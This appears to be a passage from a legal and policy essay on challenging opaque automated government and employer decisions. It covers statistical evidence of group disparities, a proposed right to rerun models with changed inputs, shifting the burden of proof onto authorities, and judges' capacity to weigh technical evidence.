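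A larger sample can rule out chance as the cause of a gap between two groups, but it does not prove an unlawful reason. Suppose the system flags 50% of people with irregular earnings and 10% of everyone else, whatever group they belong to. If half of one group and a quarter of another have irregular earnings, the system will flag 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. The gap disappears when the auditor compares people with similar earnings. The court must then decide whether the authority was justified in using irregular earnings, given that this burdens one group more.

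The figures in *Bridges* were harder to interpret. Williams reports that in one series of deployments, 66% of the police software's 188 alerts about men were false, compared with 82% of its 102 alerts about women. The difference gives a *z* of about 3, but this calculation assumes that the alerts were independent of one another, and a number of the false alerts about women matched them to the same two people on the watchlist, whose faces were unusually generic. The police officer who reviewed the figures concluded that he had seen no bias.

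Neither the gap nor the officer's conclusion settled the matter, because nobody knew how many women and men had passed the cameras without triggering an alert. The police could have tested the software on volunteers instead. Similarly, a benefits department cannot compare refusal rates by ethnicity without ethnicity data, which some claimants may not want to provide.

### A right to rerun the system

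Stewart proposes that a person who receives an adverse decision should be able to change details in her file and rerun the system to see whether the result changes. The person would have 30 days to ask for access to a separate test version, and the organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision. She could make up to 50 queries and would see the scores but not the code. A standard set of tests, taking 10 to 15 queries, would cover characteristics such as age and sex.

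In one of Stewart's examples, hiring software scores a 58-year-old woman at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and her score rises to 0.71. The increase gives her a ground for appeal, and the employer must then justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change that should not matter, such as a different name, moved her by more than 15 percentile points relative to other applicants. Smaller shifts would count if she was close to the threshold or if at least three tests fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

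The person chooses what to test, whereas with a counterfactual explanation the authority chooses which change to tell her about. The hypothetical benefit claimant could change only her postcode and see whether her risk score fell. If the department replied that its official had reached the same conclusion independently, Stewart would still require it to justify the change in her score. He argues that either the score influenced the official or there was little point in using it. These are not quite the only possibilities, since a department might use scores only to decide which files to open first, but it would at least have to disclose that.

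This right could expose a hidden reason inside the software, such as the postcode, but not one in an official's mind. It would also miss some simple errors. Robodebt's calculation used annual income, so changing the fortnight in which a person earned it would have made no difference unless the test let her enter fortnightly earnings. In Houston, testing one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district.

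Stewart supports the proposal with 168 disputes about algorithms. Of the 120 that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they obtained evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 in which they did not. He warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people brought and pursued. Lawyers turn down claims they can't prove, and strong claims may be more likely to win disclosure. He also classified all the cases himself and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so some of them may simply have had better arguments. The figures do not show that a right to rerun software would make claimants win more often.

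The cost is also uncertain. Stewart expects it to be a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying a system, partly because Americans dispute their credit records about 8 million times a year, equivalent to 4% of the 200 million people with active credit. But most of those people have not just been refused something, and people who have may be more likely to ask for a test. For a department that refused a million claims, tests at $10 each would cost $400,000 if 4% of the claimants asked for one and $4 million if 40% did. The department would also have to pay to build the test system and preserve old versions of the model.

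The limit of 50 queries makes it harder for one person to learn how to cheat, although 100 people who pooled their results could make 5,000. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives. An organisation could also cheat by making its software behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions, so he suggests unannounced audits as a deterrent. He accepts that many people would need professional help to choose useful tests, and proposes publicly funded testing services.

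### Shifting the burden of proof

Someone who challenges a decision in judicial review normally has to prove that it was unlawful. If nobody can explain how an automated system reached its result, the challenger will usually lose for lack of evidence. The fifth proposal would make the authority bear the risk of losing for that reason instead. Criminal courts, by contrast, presume that computers work properly.

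The mildest proposal concerns disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest that a large difference between groups, or a pattern of mistakes that mostly go one way, should create a rebuttable presumption that the authority must disclose more. They treat such patterns as reasons to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. In the South African grant case, the judge inferred an ulterior purpose partly because wrongful refusals kept spending within budget. Under this proposal, the government would have had to explain why it chose the checks, which might have produced better evidence of its purpose.

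A stronger version would let the judge rule against an authority that still had no adequate explanation. Stewart would shift the burden of proof to an organisation that had failed to keep the evidence needed for a test. He compares this with a rule that lets courts draw a conclusion against a party that loses evidence it should have preserved. Such a rule would give authorities a reason to keep records and test their systems before anyone sued, although it would not uncover the fault.

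If an authority could defend only a tool whose reasoning it could describe, an accurate tool could be rejected because it is hard to explain. Suppose the authority can choose between a simple tool that is right in 80% of cases and a complicated one that is right in 90%. Over 10,000 decisions, the simple tool would make 1,000 more mistakes, but the authority might choose it because it is easier to defend. A better rule would also let the authority rely on other evidence, for example that the tool performs well on people like the claimant and that changing her postcode does not alter its results.

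How much the authority must prove could also depend on what the person stands to lose. Williams discusses a Supreme Court ruling that prisoners need genuine and meaningful disclosure of the reasons for a decision so that they can respond to it. She thinks an authority probably could not lawfully use a very opaque system when someone's liberty is at stake. A rating that only affects which files an official reads first might need much less justification.

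Courts would also have to decide what a claimant must show before the burden of proof shifts. Requiring a statistical gap is a reasonable compromise between accepting a bare allegation and demanding proof of a specific fault, but only if claimants can't pick whichever comparison looks bad. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons in a fair system should expect about one to have a *z* of 2 or more by chance.

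### Opacity as a choice by buyers and builders

The fifth proposal is fairer if authorities can largely ensure that they can explain their systems. Cofone and Strandburg focus on deliberate secrecy and think people often exaggerate the technical difficulty of disclosure. They describe secrecy as a *principal-agent problem*, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may put their own interests first. A car owner who can't see under the bonnet, for example, depends on a mechanic who profits from repairs. For government software, the public is the principal, and the authority and its suppliers are the agents.

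An authority that has bought a poor system benefits from keeping the system's faults secret, so a court should not accept at face value its claim that disclosure would help cheats or reveal a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both concerns are sometimes real. If people learn how to get benefits they don't deserve, the system becomes less useful. But Cofone and Strandburg don't count it as gaming the system when someone uses the information to become genuinely eligible or to avoid an unjustified refusal.

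These proposals would also give different information to different people. An authority could publish its error rates without telling a fraudster how to avoid detection or giving a competitor the code. The authority can usually describe the training data and the main design choices, even if nobody can explain an individual output. A court could let an independent expert see more under a duty of confidence.

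This account fits Idaho well, since the state claimed trade secrecy for a spreadsheet that its own staff had made for a public programme. It fits less well with what Cobbe and colleagues call *unwitting opacity*, when people do not record something because they don't realise anyone will need it, or with the software in Cardiff, which deleted data to protect people's privacy. A court that treated every gap in the evidence as self-serving would misjudge such cases, although a duty to keep records would help with many of them.

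If opacity is partly a choice, an authority has the most control over it before signing a contract. Cobbe and colleagues recommend terms that let the authority audit the supplier or compel the supplier to provide information. Williams doubts that suppliers will always agree to hand over their training data. A single police force may have little bargaining power, but a national government could refuse to buy from any supplier that rejected such terms. According to Williams, French legislation requires the government to publish the source code it uses. Publishing the code helps people understand software that follows written rules, but it helps much less with a machine-learning model.

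### Whether judges could do the work

All five proposals would require judges to deal with more technical evidence. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal said it was not its role to decide between the two sides' witnesses on possible bias. Williams observes that the court then did something very similar, because it could not tell the police their inquiries were inadequate without saying what was missing. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think judges can learn what they need to know and that lack of access to information may be the bigger problem. The Supreme Court was less confident in 2021, when it rejected a test that might have required judges to assess statistics about a whole policy.

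An expert could explain the calculation for the 30% and 20% groups in minutes, but deciding which people to compare is harder. If the authority compares only claimants with similar earnings, it may hide the effect of a factor it should not have used. If the claimant ignores earnings, she may make a lawful difference look discriminatory. Judges are used to asking whether a factor is legally relevant, but they would need the experts to show how each choice of comparison group changed the result.

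Williams suggests that a regulator could examine a supplier's confidential data and award a "kitemark", a British term for a quality certificate, to systems that passed. Under this proposal, an authority using an approved system would have met its equality duty. Sales has proposed an "Algorithm Commission" to advise the government, Parliament and the courts, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards. Either body could examine a system once instead of leaving each claimant to pay for her own expert.

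Judges might, however, come to trust a certificate as they trusted Horizon. A regulator that tested software on one police force's watchlist might not notice that the software made more mistakes with another force's. A claimant would therefore need to see what the regulator had tested and be allowed to show that the authority was using the system differently.
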